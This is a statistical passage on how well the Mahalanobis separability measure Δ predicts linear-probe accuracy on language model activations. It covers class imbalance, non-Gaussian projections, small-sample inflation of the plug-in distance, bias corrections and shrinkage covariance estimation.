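When $\Delta$ is near zero, accuracy and AUROC rise almost linearly, by about 0.20 and 0.28 per unit of $\Delta$. The gains then shrink quickly. The first unit raises accuracy by 19 points and the fourth by about 4. Doubling $\Delta$ from 6 to 12 removes only about one error per thousand.

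The same error in $\Delta$ changes the predicted accuracy more when $\Delta$ is small. If the true value is 1 and the estimate is 1.5, the predicted accuracy is 8 points too high. If the true value is 6 and the estimate is 6.5, it is less than a tenth of a point too high. A forecast for an easy task can therefore be very close to the true accuracy even when the estimate of $\Delta$ is poor.

The flat part of the curve also limits what we can learn about the activations from a probe score. Hai and Li studied probes for social bias, using pairs of sentences that differ only in a demographic word such as "man" or "woman". They estimated $\Delta$ at about 8 to 40 in six language models, and AUROC was close to 1 for all six. Since AUROC exceeds 0.997 once $\Delta$ reaches 4, they conclude that it cannot be used to rank the models. Layers can be hard to rank for the same reason. If five layers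 have a $\Delta$ above 8, a probe at any of them will probably make no errors on 1,000 test examples.

Plotting raw $\Delta$ against accuracy can therefore make a perfect relation look weak, because the points follow a curve. Applying $\Phi$ to $\Delta$ first straightens the curve.

### Unequal class sizes

Suppose a share $\pi$ of the examples is positive, and let $L=\log\frac{\pi}{1-\pi}$. The best threshold now moves towards the mean of the rarer class, because mistakes on the common class cost more in total. In units of the within-class standard deviation, it moves by $|L|/\Delta$, and the best accuracy becomes

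$$\pi\,\Phi\!\left(\frac{\Delta}{2}+\frac{L}{\Delta}\right)+(1-\pi)\,\Phi\!\left(\frac{\Delta}{2}-\frac{L}{\Delta}\right).$$

With $\pi$ = ½, $L$ is 0 and the earlier formula returns. Here is what happens when only 10% of the examples are positive.

| $\Delta$ | Best accuracy | Share of positives the probe finds |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 90.1% | 4% |
| 2 | 93.0% | 46% |
| 3 | 96.6% | 78% |
| 4 | 98.8% | 93% |

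When 90% of examples are negative, a classifier that always predicts "negative" is 90% accurate. At $\Delta$ = 1, the best probe improves on that by only a tenth of a percentage point, and it still predicts "negative" for almost every example. Many experimenters weight the classes equally during training, which moves the threshold back to the midpoint between the class means. At $\Delta$ = 2, this lowers accuracy to 84%, worse than always predicting "negative", but the probe then finds 84% of the positives. Anyone forecasting accuracy on unbalanced data therefore has to specify whether the probe is trained with equal class weights.

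AUROC avoids the problem because it doesn't depend on the class balance or the threshold. At $\Delta$ = 2, moving the threshold one standard deviation from the midpoint lowers accuracy on balanced data from 84% to 74% but leaves AUROC at 0.92. If a probe's AUROC fits the formula but its accuracy is lower than predicted, a badly placed threshold is the first thing to suspect.

### More than two classes

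With $C$ equally common Gaussian classes that share a covariance, the best rule assigns each activation to the class whose mean is nearest in Mahalanobis distance, which makes all the boundaries flat. As Lin and colleagues note, the error depends only on the Mahalanobis distances between pairs of classes. But it generally has no simple formula, because an activation can be nearer to several wrong means than to its own, and how often this happens depends on the arrangement of all the means.

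Bounds are easy, though. Let $\Delta_{ij}$ be the distance between classes $i$ and $j$. An example of class $i$ is nearer to mean $j$ with probability $\Phi(-\Delta_{ij}/2)$. The error for class $i$ is at least the largest of these probabilities and at most their sum:

$$\max_{j\ne i}\Phi\!\left(-\frac{\Delta_{ij}}{2}\right)\;\le\;\text{error}_i\;\le\;\sum_{j\ne i}\Phi\!\left(-\frac{\Delta_{ij}}{2}\right).$$

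For the three classes in an equilateral triangle with sides of 4.9, the error lies between 0.7% and 1.4%, which is tight enough for most purposes. The bounds widen as classes get more numerous or closer together. For ten classes that are all 4 apart, the bounds are 2.3% and 20.5%. Because this arrangement is symmetrical, the true error can be computed with a one-dimensional integral, and it is 12.5%. So a distance that gives 98% accuracy with two classes gives 87.5% with ten. If the ten classes are only 2 apart, the upper bound is 143%, which is uninformative because error can't exceed 100%.

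Lin and colleagues support the trace ratio for multi-class problems with a proposition that, under isotropic noise, a larger ratio means a larger average separation between classes. This is correct because the ratio is then proportional to the average squared distance between pairs of classes. But most errors come from the closest pairs, and moving an already remote class further away raises the average without preventing those errors.

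### Only the projection has to be Gaussian

The derivation uses only the distribution of the scores along $w$, so it's enough for each class to be Gaussian after projection onto the probe. This is a much weaker assumption than Gaussian activations in thousands of dimensions, which no real activations satisfy exactly. Ying and colleagues state the assumption in the weaker form.

There is reason to expect that projections of high-dimensional data are often close to Gaussian. A score is a weighted sum of thousands of coordinates, and by the central limit theorem such a sum tends to be nearly Gaussian if no small group of coordinates dominates it and dependence among the coordinates is limited. Persi Diaconis and David Freedman proved a geometric version. If the data points lie at about the same distance from their centre, and most pairs are nearly at right angles as seen from it, then most directions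 give nearly Gaussian projections.

"Most directions" means directions picked at random, but training does not pick the probe's direction at random. Suppose the negative class forms two clumps, one of false statements about geography and one of false statements about arithmetic. A random direction in a 4,096-dimensional space will barely separate the clumps, but the probe's direction may well do so, because training favors directions along which groups of examples differ greatly. The theorem's conditions can also fail. Projections have heavy tails if some activations are much longer than others, and a few high-variance "rogue" dimensions can dominate the sum.

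Ying and colleagues checked how close the projections were to Gaussian in three language models, using 24 datasets on truthfulness, gender and general language tasks. On the scale they appear to use, a Gaussian has a skewness (lopsidedness) and kurtosis (tail weight) of 0. Skewness was within ±0.5 in 73% of cases, and kurtosis was within ±1 in 79%. So most projections were roughly bell-shaped, but around a quarter were noticeably lopsided. Some had very heavy tails, mainly on a dataset of sycophantic lies, and Ying and colleagues acknowledge that their guarantees don't cover heavy tails. They averaged the activations over the tokens of each response, which probably makes the projections more Gaussian than single-token ones.

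Replacing each Gaussian with a Laplace distribution of the same variance, which has a sharper peak and heavier tails, raises the best accuracy at $\Delta$ = 1 from 69% to 75%, because more of each class lies close to its mean. At $\Delta$ = 4 the best accuracy falls from 97.7% to 97.0%, and at $\Delta$ = 6 the error rises from 0.13% to 0.7%. In relative terms, the formula is least reliable for very accurate probes, because their few errors come from the far tails, where a central limit approximation is least accurate.

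$\Delta$ can also rank layers wrongly, even when every value is exact, if the shape of the noise changes from layer to layer. Accuracy rises with $\Delta$ within each noise family, but the curve differs between families. For example, a layer with Laplace noise and $\Delta$ = 1.2 allows 79% accuracy, while a layer with Gaussian noise and $\Delta$ = 1.5 allows 77%.

Hai and Li work out a case that arises from ordinary data collection. Only a share $\alpha$ of their texts mentions a demographic group. The others are neutral, with random labels, and in the model their activations centre on the midpoint between the two groups. Each class is then a mixture of two bell curves. If the groups are a Mahalanobis distance $s$ apart in the texts that mention them, the best possible AUROC is

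$$\alpha^2\,\Phi\!\left(\frac{s}{\sqrt2}\right)+2\alpha(1-\alpha)\,\Phi\!\left(\frac{s}{2\sqrt2}\right)+\frac{(1-\alpha)^2}{2}.$$

The first term covers pairs in which both texts mention a group. The second covers pairs in which one text is neutral, where the separation in score is only half as large. The last covers pairs of neutral texts, which the probe can order no better than chance.

When $\alpha$ = 0.3 and $s$ = 10, the exact AUROC is 0.755. If $\Delta$ is computed from all the texts, the gap between the class means is 3, and the within-class standard deviation is 2.5 instead of 1 because each class mixes neutral and marked texts. The Gaussian formula then uses $\Delta$ = 1.2 and gives an AUROC of 0.80. As $s$ grows without limit, the exact AUROC stays at 0.755 while the formula's rises to 0.82. AUROC can therefore stop responding to the distance between groups while it is still well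 below 1. A nonlinear probe would have the same limit, since the neutral texts contain nothing to detect.

### Unequal covariances

The AUROC formula holds unchanged when the class covariances are unequal, because the variance of the difference between two scores is the sum of the two class variances. Ying and colleagues therefore define $\Delta$ with the average of the two class covariances, which is how $S_W$ is defined here.

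The formula must use the plain average of the two class variances, even when one class is much larger. Suppose that along some direction the negatives have a variance of 1, the positives have a variance of 9 and the means are 2 apart. The plain average is 5 and the AUROC is 0.74. Some papers instead weight the variances by class size. If only 10% of the examples are positive, this lowers the average to 1.8, and the formula gives 0.85.

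Another easy mistake is to use the total covariance, the spread of all activations around the overall mean. For two balanced classes this equals $S_W+\frac14\delta\delta^\top$, so it counts part of the signal as noise. Using it in place of $S_W$ changes $\Delta^2$ to $\Delta^2/(1+\Delta^2/4)$, which never exceeds 4. A true $\Delta$ of 4 would come out as 1.79, and the forecast accuracy would be 81% instead of 98%. The layers would still be ranked correctly, because the altered quantity increases with $\Delta$.

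Accuracy behaves differently from AUROC. If the two classes have Gaussian scores with standard deviations $\sigma_0$ and $\sigma_1$ along the probe, and the threshold gives both the same error rate, the accuracy is $\Phi\big(w\cdot\delta/(\sigma_0+\sigma_1)\big)$. This is never below the equal-covariance value, $\Phi(\text{SNR}/2)$, because the average of two standard deviations is at most the square root of the average variance. At a given SNR, unequal spreads can therefore only raise the accuracy of a well-chosen threshold.

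The extreme case is a pair of classes with the same mean. Let class A be Gaussian with mean 0 and variance 1, and class B Gaussian with mean 0 and variance 9. $\Delta$ is 0, so the formulas give an accuracy of 50% and an AUROC of 0.5. The AUROC is right, since the difference between two scores is symmetrical around zero. But call everything below a threshold $t$ class A and everything above it class B. The accuracy is

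$$\tfrac12\big[\Phi(t)+1-\Phi(t/3)\big],$$

and it peaks where the two densities cross, at $t^2=\frac94\ln 3$, or $t\approx1.57$. There it is 62%. The rule gets 94% of class A right and 30% of class B.

A logistic probe would not learn this threshold. With zero weight and zero offset, it assigns every example a probability of ½. The slope of its average loss with respect to the weight is then a quarter of the difference between the class means, which is 0. Because the loss is convex, this point is the global minimum. The fitted weight is therefore exactly zero with unlimited data, and small and random with limited data.

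The threshold at 1.57 is therefore another exception to the claim in *Convergent Evolution* that no linear probe can beat chance when $S_B=0$. It fits the paper's definition of a linear classifier as one that picks the class with the largest $w_c x+b_c$. This doesn't affect the paper's experiments, because their linear probes were logistic regressions.

A curved boundary can gain far more from unequal spreads than any threshold can. In the one-dimensional example, classifying points by their distance from zero raises accuracy from 62% to 74%. The University of Toronto's *Ringnorm dataset* page describes a larger gain in an artificial 20-dimensional problem by the statistician Leo Breiman. One class has covariance $4I$, the other has covariance $I$, and the means are 2 apart. $\Delta$ is 1.26, so the formula gives an accuracy of 74%, close to the 77% that the best linear classifier reaches.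 The best classifier of any kind has a theoretical accuracy of 98.7%. Here $\Delta$ predicts linear accuracy fairly well but indicates almost nothing about how distinct the classes are.

### A guarantee for any distribution

The means and covariances of the classes limit how bad a linear classifier can be, whatever the shape of the distributions. *Minimax Probability Machine* (Lanckriet, Bhattacharyya and colleagues) derived this limit, and *A Robust Minimax Approach to Classification* (Lanckriet, El Ghaoui and colleagues, 2002) is a later, longer version. Both look for the boundary with the smallest worst-case error over all distributions with the given means and covariances.

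The starting point is a one-sided form of Chebyshev's inequality. Whatever the distribution, the probability of landing at least $d$ standard deviations beyond the mean on one chosen side is at most $1/(1+d^2)$. Place the threshold equally many standard deviations from both class means. That number is

$$\kappa=\frac{w\cdot\delta}{\sigma_0+\sigma_1},$$

and each class then has an accuracy of at least $\kappa^2/(1+\kappa^2)$. The method chooses $w$ to make $\kappa$ as large as possible. With equal covariances the answer is Fisher's direction once more, and $\kappa=\Delta/2$. Lanckriet and colleagues point out that Gaussian classes lead to the same boundary, with $\Phi(\kappa)$ as the accuracy in place of the guarantee.

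The guaranteed accuracy is much lower than the Gaussian value. At $\Delta$ = 4, it is 80%, compared with 98% for Gaussian classes. At $\Delta$ = 2, it is 50%, which is no better than chance for two balanced classes. A guarantee of 98% requires $\Delta$ = 14.

Their experiments on five standard datasets compare the guarantee with measured accuracy. The guarantee determines $\kappa$, so one can also work out the Gaussian value for each dataset, shown in the middle column.

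| Dataset | Guaranteed accuracy | Gaussian value $\Phi(\kappa)$ | Measured accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Twonorm | 80.2% | 98% | 96.0% |
| Breast cancer | 84.4% | 99% | 97.2% |
| Ionosphere | 63.3% | 91% | 85.4% |
| Pima diabetes | 31.2% | 75% | 73.8% |
| Sonar | 62.4% | 90% | 75.1% |

Twonorm is the cleanest test because it meets the Gaussian assumptions exactly. According to the University of Toronto's description, its two classes are Gaussian in 20 dimensions with unit variance, and their means are at $2/\sqrt{20}$ and $-2/\sqrt{20}$ in every coordinate. Therefore $\Delta$ = 4, and the theoretical error of 2.3% equals $\Phi(-2)$. The guarantee held on all five datasets but was never close to the measured accuracy. The Gaussian value was closer than the guarantee except on Sonar, where it was 15 points too high and the guarantee was 13 points too low. All five Gaussian values were too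 high, as expected if sampling error had inflated the estimates of $\kappa$.

Some distributions attain the guarantee. For $\Delta$ = 4, put 80% of class A at −2.5 and 20% at 0, and make class B its mirror image. Both classes have variance 1, their means are at −2 and 2, and the midpoint threshold is 80% accurate if points exactly on the boundary count as errors. After seeing the data, one could move the threshold slightly to assign all the points at 0 to one class, which raises accuracy to 90%. The guarantee is for a boundary fixed in advance from the means and covariances alone, so it is a pessimistic estimate of the best linear classifier's accuracy on particular data. It also doesn't directly cover a logistic probe, which minimises a different loss and may find a different boundary. *An Extension of a Minimax Approach to Multiple Classification* extends the worst-case method to more than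 two classes.

There is no matching upper limit on accuracy. If 90% of class A is at 1/3 and 10% is at −3, the class has mean 0 and variance 1. If 90% of class B is at 2/3 and 10% is at 4, it has mean 1 and the same variance. For $\Delta = 1$, the Gaussian formula gives 69%, but a threshold at 0.5 separates these classes perfectly. More lopsided versions of this example are perfectly separable for any $\Delta$ above zero.

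Even an exact $\Delta$ orders layers reliably only if the classes at every layer are Gaussian with a shared covariance, or at least have Gaussian projections if the target is AUROC. Without these assumptions, a layer with $\Delta$ = 4 is guaranteed at least 80% accuracy, while a layer with $\Delta$ = 1 may allow 100%. Whether $\Delta$ works better than this on real activations has to be tested, and the answer depends first on how well $\Delta$ can be estimated from a limited number of examples.

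## Why limited data inflates the measure and weakens the probe

In practice the true class means and the true $S_W$ are unknown, so people usually estimate $\Delta$ by putting the sample means and sample covariance into its formula. With limited data, this plug-in estimate $D$ is too large on average. A probe trained on the same examples also does worse than the best linear probe. The forecast from $D$ is therefore too high for the best linear probe, and even further above what the trained probe achieves.

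### How far the plug-in distance overshoots

Suppose two Gaussian classes share a covariance and supply $n_1$ and $n_2$ examples with $d$ coordinates each. Let $n=n_1+n_2$ and $v=n-2$.

The difference of the sample means is $\delta$ plus a random error. Along any axis, the variance of this error is $1/n_1+1/n_2$ times the within-class variance. The error is as likely to shrink the gap along an axis as to widen it, but because the distance formula squares the gap, the error adds to the squared distance on average. Each of the $d$ axes contributes $1/n_1+1/n_2$, so if the covariance were known exactly, the average squared distance would be $\Delta^2+d(1/n_1+1/n_2)$.

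Estimating the covariance makes the overshoot worse. A sample covariance is too small along some directions and too large along others, and inverting it gives the most weight to the directions where it is too small. Wang and Jiang (2018), in *On the dimension effect of regularized linear discriminant analysis*, use a standard result that the inverse is on average $v/(v-d-1)$ times the true inverse. For Gaussian data the errors in the means and in the covariance are independent, so the two effects multiply:

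$$E[D^2]=\frac{v}{v-d-1}\left(\Delta^2+d\left(\frac1{n_1}+\frac1{n_2}\right)\right).$$

With $d$ = 100, 250 examples per class, and no real difference between the classes, the first factor is 498/397 = 1.25 and the bracketed term is 100 × 0.008 = 0.8, so $D^2$ is about 1. The formula $\Phi(D/2)$ then predicts 69% accuracy, although the true accuracy is 50%.

The size of the smaller class matters most. If the same 500 examples are split into 50 and 450, the bracketed term grows to 2.2 and the forecast for two identical classes is 80%.

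Language model activations typically have far more than 100 dimensions. With $d$ = 4,096 and 500 examples, the sample covariance has rank at most 498 and no inverse, so $D$ can't be computed. Shrinkage and PCA are the usual solutions. With 4,200 examples the inverse exists, but $D$ is about 13 even for identical classes. It would take roughly 260,000 examples to bring the forecast for identical classes down to 55%.

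Benussi, Kosmidis and colleagues (2026), in *Focused median bias reduction*, measured the inflation by simulating a million datasets for each setting. With two classes, 30 dimensions and 128 examples, the plug-in squared distance was 2.6 too high on average and fell below the true value in only 1.1% of the datasets. Judging by the reported biases, the true squared distance was about 3.9, which allows an accuracy of at most 84%, while the average estimate was about 6.5, which predicts 90%. With 1,024 examples, the estimate was 0.25 too high on average.

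### What a trained probe loses

Linear discriminant analysis (LDA) is the classifier that uses the sample version of Fisher's direction and puts the threshold midway between the sample means. Its accuracy has a known limit when $d$ and $n$ are both large. For classes of equal size, with $g=d/n$ below 1, it is

$$\Phi\!\left(\frac{\Delta^2\sqrt{1-g}}{2\sqrt{\Delta^2+4g}}\right).$$

According to *High-Dimensional Asymptotics of Prediction* (2015), Deev derived the error rate in 1970 and Raudys in 1972. Raudys and Young (2004) write in their review *Results in statistical discriminant analysis* that both belonged to a Soviet school whose results were mostly unknown to Western statisticians. Wang and Jiang prove a version that also covers unequal classes.

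At $\Delta$ = 2 and $g$ = 0.2, the trained classifier reaches 79% accuracy, compared with an ideal 84%. Wang and Jiang separate the effect of estimating the means from that of estimating the covariance. With the true covariance and estimated means, accuracy would be 82%, because the estimated direction picks up noise from many axes that contain no signal. With the true means and an estimated covariance, it would be 81%.

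The table gives the results for 250 examples per class. The forecasts come from the average $D^2$.

| Dimensions $d$ | Forecast, identical classes | Forecast, $\Delta$ = 2 | Trained LDA, $\Delta$ = 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 56% | 85% | 84% |
| 50 | 63% | 87% | 82% |
| 100 | 69% | 89% | 79% |
| 250 | 84% | 96% | 72% |
| 400 | 98% | 99.9% | 63% |

The best possible linear accuracy at $\Delta$ = 2 is 84% in every row. As dimensions are added, the forecast accuracy rises towards 100%, while the trained classifier's accuracy falls towards chance.

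Both changes have the same cause. For equal classes, $d(1/n_1+1/n_2)$ is $4g$, and in high dimensions $D^2$ is close to $(\Delta^2+4g)/(1-g)$. Comparing this with the accuracy formula shows that the trained probe's SNR is

$$\text{SNR}_{\text{trained}}\approx\frac{\Delta^2}{D}.$$

So the true $\Delta$ is the geometric mean of the plug-in distance $D$ and the SNR that the probe attains. If $D$ is 20% above $\Delta$, the probe's SNR is about 17% below $\Delta$.

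Unequal class sizes also shift the threshold. With 50 and 450 examples, $d$ = 100 and $\Delta$ = 2, LDA classifies about 65% of the rare class correctly and 85% of the common one. Wang and Jiang derive a correction to the threshold that makes the two accuracies equal and raises their average from 75% to 76%, without changing AUROC.

These figures are for LDA, but most probes are logistic regressions with a penalty on large weights, which usually helps when $d$ is close to $n$ or larger. The mean-difference probe, which ignores the covariance, gives a rough idea of how much. Wang and Jiang show that under isotropic noise its accuracy is the LDA formula without the factor $\sqrt{1-g}$, which gives 77% instead of 63% at $d$ = 400. The LDA formula is therefore a poor forecast for a well-penalised probe once $g$ is large, although it does describe a probe that inverts the raw sample covariance.

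### The offset of the trace ratio

$J$ is also biased upwards, but by a different amount. The squared length of the error in the mean difference averages $(1/n_1+1/n_2)\,\text{tr}(S_W)$, and the denominator of $J$ is $2\,\text{tr}(S_W)$. So the measured value is roughly

$$J+\frac12\left(\frac1{n_1}+\frac1{n_2}\right).$$

The offset of the trace ratio is half as large. $J$ involves no matrix inverse, so there is no inflation factor and no limit on $d$. If the classes are the same size, this offset also holds for unequal covariances and non-Gaussian data.

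With 250 examples per class, the offset is 0.004, which is four times the $J$ of 0.001 in the earlier example with isotropic noise in 2,304 dimensions. The measured value would be about 0.005, and putting that into $\Delta^2=2dJ$ gives a forecast of 99% accuracy instead of 86%.

### Why the layers can keep their order

Most experimenters run the same examples through every layer, and in most language models every layer has the same width. Then $n_1$, $n_2$ and $d$ are constant across layers, so $E[D^2]$ is the same increasing function of $\Delta^2$ at each one. The accuracy of trained LDA also increases with $\Delta$ when $g$ is fixed. The following comparison of three layers uses 250 examples per class and $d = 100$.

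| True $\Delta$ | Forecast from average $D^2$ | Trained LDA |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 77% | 63% |
| 2 | 89% | 79% |
| 3 | 96% | 90% |

Every forecast is wrong by 6 to 14 points, and the order is right.

This protection disappears if the layers differ in width, as they often do in image networks, or if the comparison is between models. Suppose one set of activations has 50 dimensions and $\Delta$ = 2, and another has 250 dimensions and $\Delta$ = 1.5, with 500 examples for each. The forecast accuracy is 87% for the narrower set and 93% for the wider one, but trained LDA would reach 82% and 65%, so the forecasts rank the two sets in the wrong order. The offset in $J$ doesn't depend on width, so this particular problem doesn't affect it.

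Bias is the average error over many datasets, but an experimenter has only one, so the random error in $D$ also matters. With $d$ = 100, 250 examples per class and $\Delta$ = 2, the standard deviation of $D$ is about 0.13. If two layers have true distances of 2.0 and 2.1 and their errors are independent, $D$ ranks them in the wrong order about 29% of the time. A layer with $\Delta$ = 3 would almost never be ranked below either.

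Different layers share some of their error in $D$, which makes comparisons between them more reliable. An invertible linear map leaves $D$ unchanged, so if one layer's activations were an invertible linear map of the previous layer's, both values of $D$ would contain exactly the same error. Neighbouring layers should come fairly close to this. Distant layers share less of their error, so a comparison between an early and a late peak is probably the least reliable.

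The measured $J$ also varies more from sample to sample when the noise lies mostly in a few directions. For identical classes, its standard deviation is the offset times $\sqrt{2/r}$, where $r=\text{tr}(S_W)^2/\text{tr}(S_W^2)$ is roughly the number of directions that contribute to the noise. With isotropic noise in 1,001 dimensions, the standard deviation is 4% of the offset. In the earlier example with one "rogue" dimension, $r$ is 1.2 and the standard deviation is 129% of the offset. With 250 examples per class, this standard deviation is 0.005, nearly 30 times the true $J$ for classes that differ along an ordinary coordinate. The same examples can therefore give a fairly stable $J$ at one layer and one that is mostly noise at another.

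### Inflation in real probe scores

Guo, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *HalluTracer*, used activations from all layers of a language model together to predict whether a statement is true. They trained a logistic probe at every layer, which gave each statement 28 to 64 scores, one per layer. They combined these scores in two ways, by a plain average and by Fisher's direction estimated from the training data. They tested six models on three collections of true and false statements, for a total of 18 conditions.

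In the training data, the SNR of Fisher's direction was 2 to 12% higher than that of the plain average. The advantage was smaller on held-out data in all 18 conditions, and in four of them Fisher's direction had the lower SNR. With Mistral-Small-24B on the HaluEval2 collection, its SNR was 3.9% higher in training but 3.3% lower on held-out data.

Some of this shrinkage may come from the layer probes, which had already seen the training statements. A second experiment avoids that ambiguity because Guo and colleagues kept the probes fixed and re-estimated only the means and covariance from smaller and smaller parts of the training data. As the Gaussian theory predicts, using less data raised the measure and weakened the classifier. At one sixteenth of the data, the apparent advantage had grown to between 12 and 59%, while the held-out AUROC had fallen 0.2 to 9.2 points below that of the plain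 average.

The sizes of the losses also fit reasonably well. The 9.2-point loss was for Qwen2.5-32B on the HELM collection, with 64 scores per statement and about 75 training examples in the smaller class. If the other class was about as large, $g$ is 0.43. Using the plain average's SNR of 1.74 as a stand-in for $\Delta$, the LDA formula predicts an AUROC of 0.77, and the measured value was 0.79. For Llama-2-7B on the same collection, it predicts 0.82, and the measured value was 0.84.

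This experiment used at most 64 dimensions, and the full dataset had at least hundreds of examples per class. Raw activations have thousands of dimensions, so they would inflate the measure far more.

HalluTracer also shows how unstable the choice of layer can be. Guo and colleagues picked the layer whose probe scores had the highest SNR in the training data, and repeated this for five splits. The same layer was picked in all five splits in only four of the 18 conditions. For Qwen2.5-7B on HELM, the five splits gave five different layers. The plain average over layers, which requires no layer selection, had a held-out AUROC 0.55 to 5.15 points higher than the selected layer in every condition.

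### Eigenvalue gaps and stability

Huang (2025), in *Spectral Identifiability for Interpretable Probe Geometry*, proposes a check for whether there is enough data to trust a probe. The check applies to probes restricted to the $k$ directions in which the activations are largest, which are the leading eigenvectors of the average of $hh^\top$. Huang calls this average the "Fisher operator", but it is not a Fisher ratio and doesn't use the labels.

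Let $\varepsilon$ be the largest error that the sample version of this matrix makes along any direction, and let the gap be the difference between its $k$-th and $(k+1)$-th eigenvalues. If the gap is wide, sampling error can't easily confuse a direction inside the set with one outside it. Huang's theorem bounds the angle $\theta$ between the true and estimated sets of directions by

$$\sin\theta\le\frac{\varepsilon}{\text{gap}},$$

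and concludes that the probe is stable when $\varepsilon$ is smaller than the gap. The error falls roughly as $1/\sqrt n$, so halving the gap quadruples the number of examples needed.

The bound appears to be missing a factor of 2. Suppose the true eigenvalues are 2 and 1, and sampling error lowers the larger by 0.6 and raises the smaller by 0.6. The estimates are then 1.4 and 1.6, so the estimated leading direction is at a right angle to the true one, even though $\varepsilon$ is 0.6, which is less than the gap of 1. A safe version of the rule would require $\varepsilon$ to be less than half the gap.

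Huang tested the rule on simulated Gaussian and heavy-tailed data with 100 to 1,000 examples, but not on a real network. Misclassification changed sharply near 500 examples. Huang describes the condition as sufficient but not necessary, since a probe can remain accurate when the gap is small.

I think the more serious limitation is that a stable set of directions may be useless. In the example with one rogue dimension, the gap is so large that a few dozen examples would be enough to find the leading direction, but the classes may differ along another one. The theorem also compares the probe with the best one inside the chosen directions and treats its weights as known, so it leaves out the error from fitting them.

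To estimate $\varepsilon$, one splits the data in half, computes the matrix on each half, and takes half the largest difference between the two matrices. This check takes little compute and may be useful before a PCA reduction, to test whether PCA would retain the same directions with new data.

### Removing the bias

The most direct remedy is to estimate Fisher's direction on one part of the data, project the held-out part onto it, and compute the SNR of the projected scores. Fixing the direction leaves only one dimension, so the inflation nearly vanishes. Recomputing $D$ on the held-out part would inflate the result again, because it would fit a new direction to that part's noise. In HalluTracer, $\Phi(\text{SNR}/\sqrt2)$ with the held-out SNR matched the measured AUROC to within 0.2 to 1.6 points.

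This estimates the performance of the trained direction rather than $\Delta$. That performance is more useful for predicting probe accuracy, but estimating it this way amounts to training and testing an LDA probe, which loses much of the simplicity that made a formula attractive.

A neater correction for $J$ is to compute the difference of the class means separately on two halves of the data and use the dot product of the two differences in place of $|\delta|^2$. The errors in the two halves are independent, so their dot product averages to zero and the offset disappears.

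Bias correction keeps all the data together. Solving the inflation formula for $\Delta^2$ gives

$$\hat\Delta^2=\frac{v-d-1}{v}D^2-d\left(\frac1{n_1}+\frac1{n_2}\right).$$

This is right on average for Gaussian classes, but it doesn't remove the variance. With $d$ = 100, 250 examples per class and no real difference, the estimate of $\Delta^2$ has a standard deviation of 0.13 around zero. An estimate one standard deviation above zero gives a forecast of 57% accuracy. About half of the estimates would be negative, and the natural choice is to set those to zero.

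Taking the square root of an unbiased $\hat\Delta^2$ and applying $\Phi$ also introduces bias. Benussi and colleagues avoid this by correcting the median instead of the mean, so that the estimate is about equally likely to be too high or too low. Any increasing function preserves that property, so the forecast accuracy has it too. With 1,024 examples in 30 dimensions, their correction reduced the average error of the squared distance between two classes from 0.25 to 0.002. With 128 examples, it overcorrected, moving the average error from 2.6 too high to 0.7 too low and leaving 79% of the estimates below the true value.

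*Notes on the Theory of Statistical Symbol Recognition* (2026) likewise recommends correcting both the plug-in distance and a second term for classes whose covariances differ. The second term is zero when the true covariances are equal, but its estimate is still positive because two sample covariances are never quite the same.

To forecast a trained LDA probe instead of the ideal one, the relation $\text{SNR}_{\text{trained}}\approx\Delta^2/D$ can be written in terms of the plug-in distance alone:

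$$\text{accuracy}\approx\Phi\!\left(\frac{(1-g)D}{2}-\frac{2g}{D}\right).$$

At $D$ = 2.45 and $g$ = 0.2, this gives 79%, which is the accuracy of trained LDA at $\Delta$ = 2. Without the correction, the forecast would be 89%.

Recomputing the measure on perhaps a hundred random shuffles of the labels shows what values to expect when the classes do not differ, without assuming anything about the shape of the data. In the example with 100 dimensions, the shuffled values of $D^2$ would average about 1.0 with a standard deviation of 0.16. A value of 1.1 with the real labels would then be no evidence of a difference, while 2 would be strong evidence.

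Subtracting the shuffled average corrects $J$ almost completely but corrects $D^2$ only partly. At $\Delta$ = 2 the average $D^2$ is 6.0, and subtracting 1.0 leaves 5.0 instead of the true value of 4. The remaining excess comes from the factor $v/(v-d-1)$, which also multiplies the real signal and which shuffling can't detect.

The shuffling also has to match how the data were collected. If the dataset contains ten paraphrases of each statement, shuffling the labels of individual texts treats the paraphrases as independent and sets the zero point too low. The labels should instead be shuffled by statement, so that all ten paraphrases still share a label. A held-out split should also keep paraphrases of the same statement together, because a direction fitted to one paraphrase will look better than it should on another.

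## Estimating separability with a shrinkage covariance

When there are too few examples to invert the within-class sample covariance, the usual remedy is to mix it with a multiple of the identity matrix. The resulting matrix gives a good direction for a classifier, but the distance computed from it can be a poor predictor of that classifier's accuracy, giving estimates that are too high or too low.

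### The shrunken matrix

Let $S$ be the within-class sample covariance and $a$ a number between 0 and 1. The shrinkage covariance is

$$S_a=(1-a)\,S+a\,\frac{\text{tr}\,S}{d}\,I.$$

The shrunken covariance $S_a$ has the same eigenvectors as $S$, but each eigenvalue moves a fraction $a$ of the way towards the average eigenvalue. This reduces large variances and increases small ones, so any $a$ above zero lifts the zero eigenvalues that prevented inversion. The trace stays the same, so shrinkage doesn't affect $J$. The shrunken distance $D_a$ is the plug-in distance with $S_a$ in place of $S$.

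Unlike the Mahalanobis distance, which is invariant to every invertible linear map, $D_a$ is invariant only to rotations and changes of overall scale. For example, multiplying one coordinate by 100 raises the average eigenvalue, so shrinkage adds more variance to every other coordinate.

### Choosing the amount of shrinkage

Olivier Ledoit and Michael Wolf (2004) proposed the standard way to choose $a$ from the data. They look for the $a$ that brings $S_a$ closest to the true covariance $\Sigma$, measured by the expected sum of squared errors over all entries, written $\|\cdot\|^2$. If $m$ is the average true eigenvalue and we treat the target $mI$ as known, this expected error is

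$$a^2\,\|\Sigma-mI\|^2+(1-a)^2\,E\|S-\Sigma\|^2.$$

The first term is the error from pulling towards a target that is wrong, and the second is the sampling noise left in $S$. The sum is smallest at

$$a^*=\frac{E\|S-\Sigma\|^2}{\|\Sigma-mI\|^2+E\|S-\Sigma\|^2}.$$

So $a^*$ is large when there is little data or the true variances are nearly equal. The formula contains the unknown $\Sigma$, but its denominator equals the expected squared distance between $S$ and $mI$, which is easy to estimate. Ledoit and Wolf estimate the numerator from the variation in individual examples' contributions to $S$, without assuming Gaussian data.

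Oracle approximating shrinkage (OAS) does assume Gaussian data, in which case the sampling noise depends only on the traces of $\Sigma$ and $\Sigma^2$. According to *Shrinkage Algorithms for MMSE Covariance Estimation* (2009), which introduced OAS, the Ledoit–Wolf estimate approaches the ideal $a$ only in large samples. OAS starts from an initial guess at $\Sigma$, computes the ideal $a$ for it, forms the shrunken matrix, and uses that as the next guess. The process converges to

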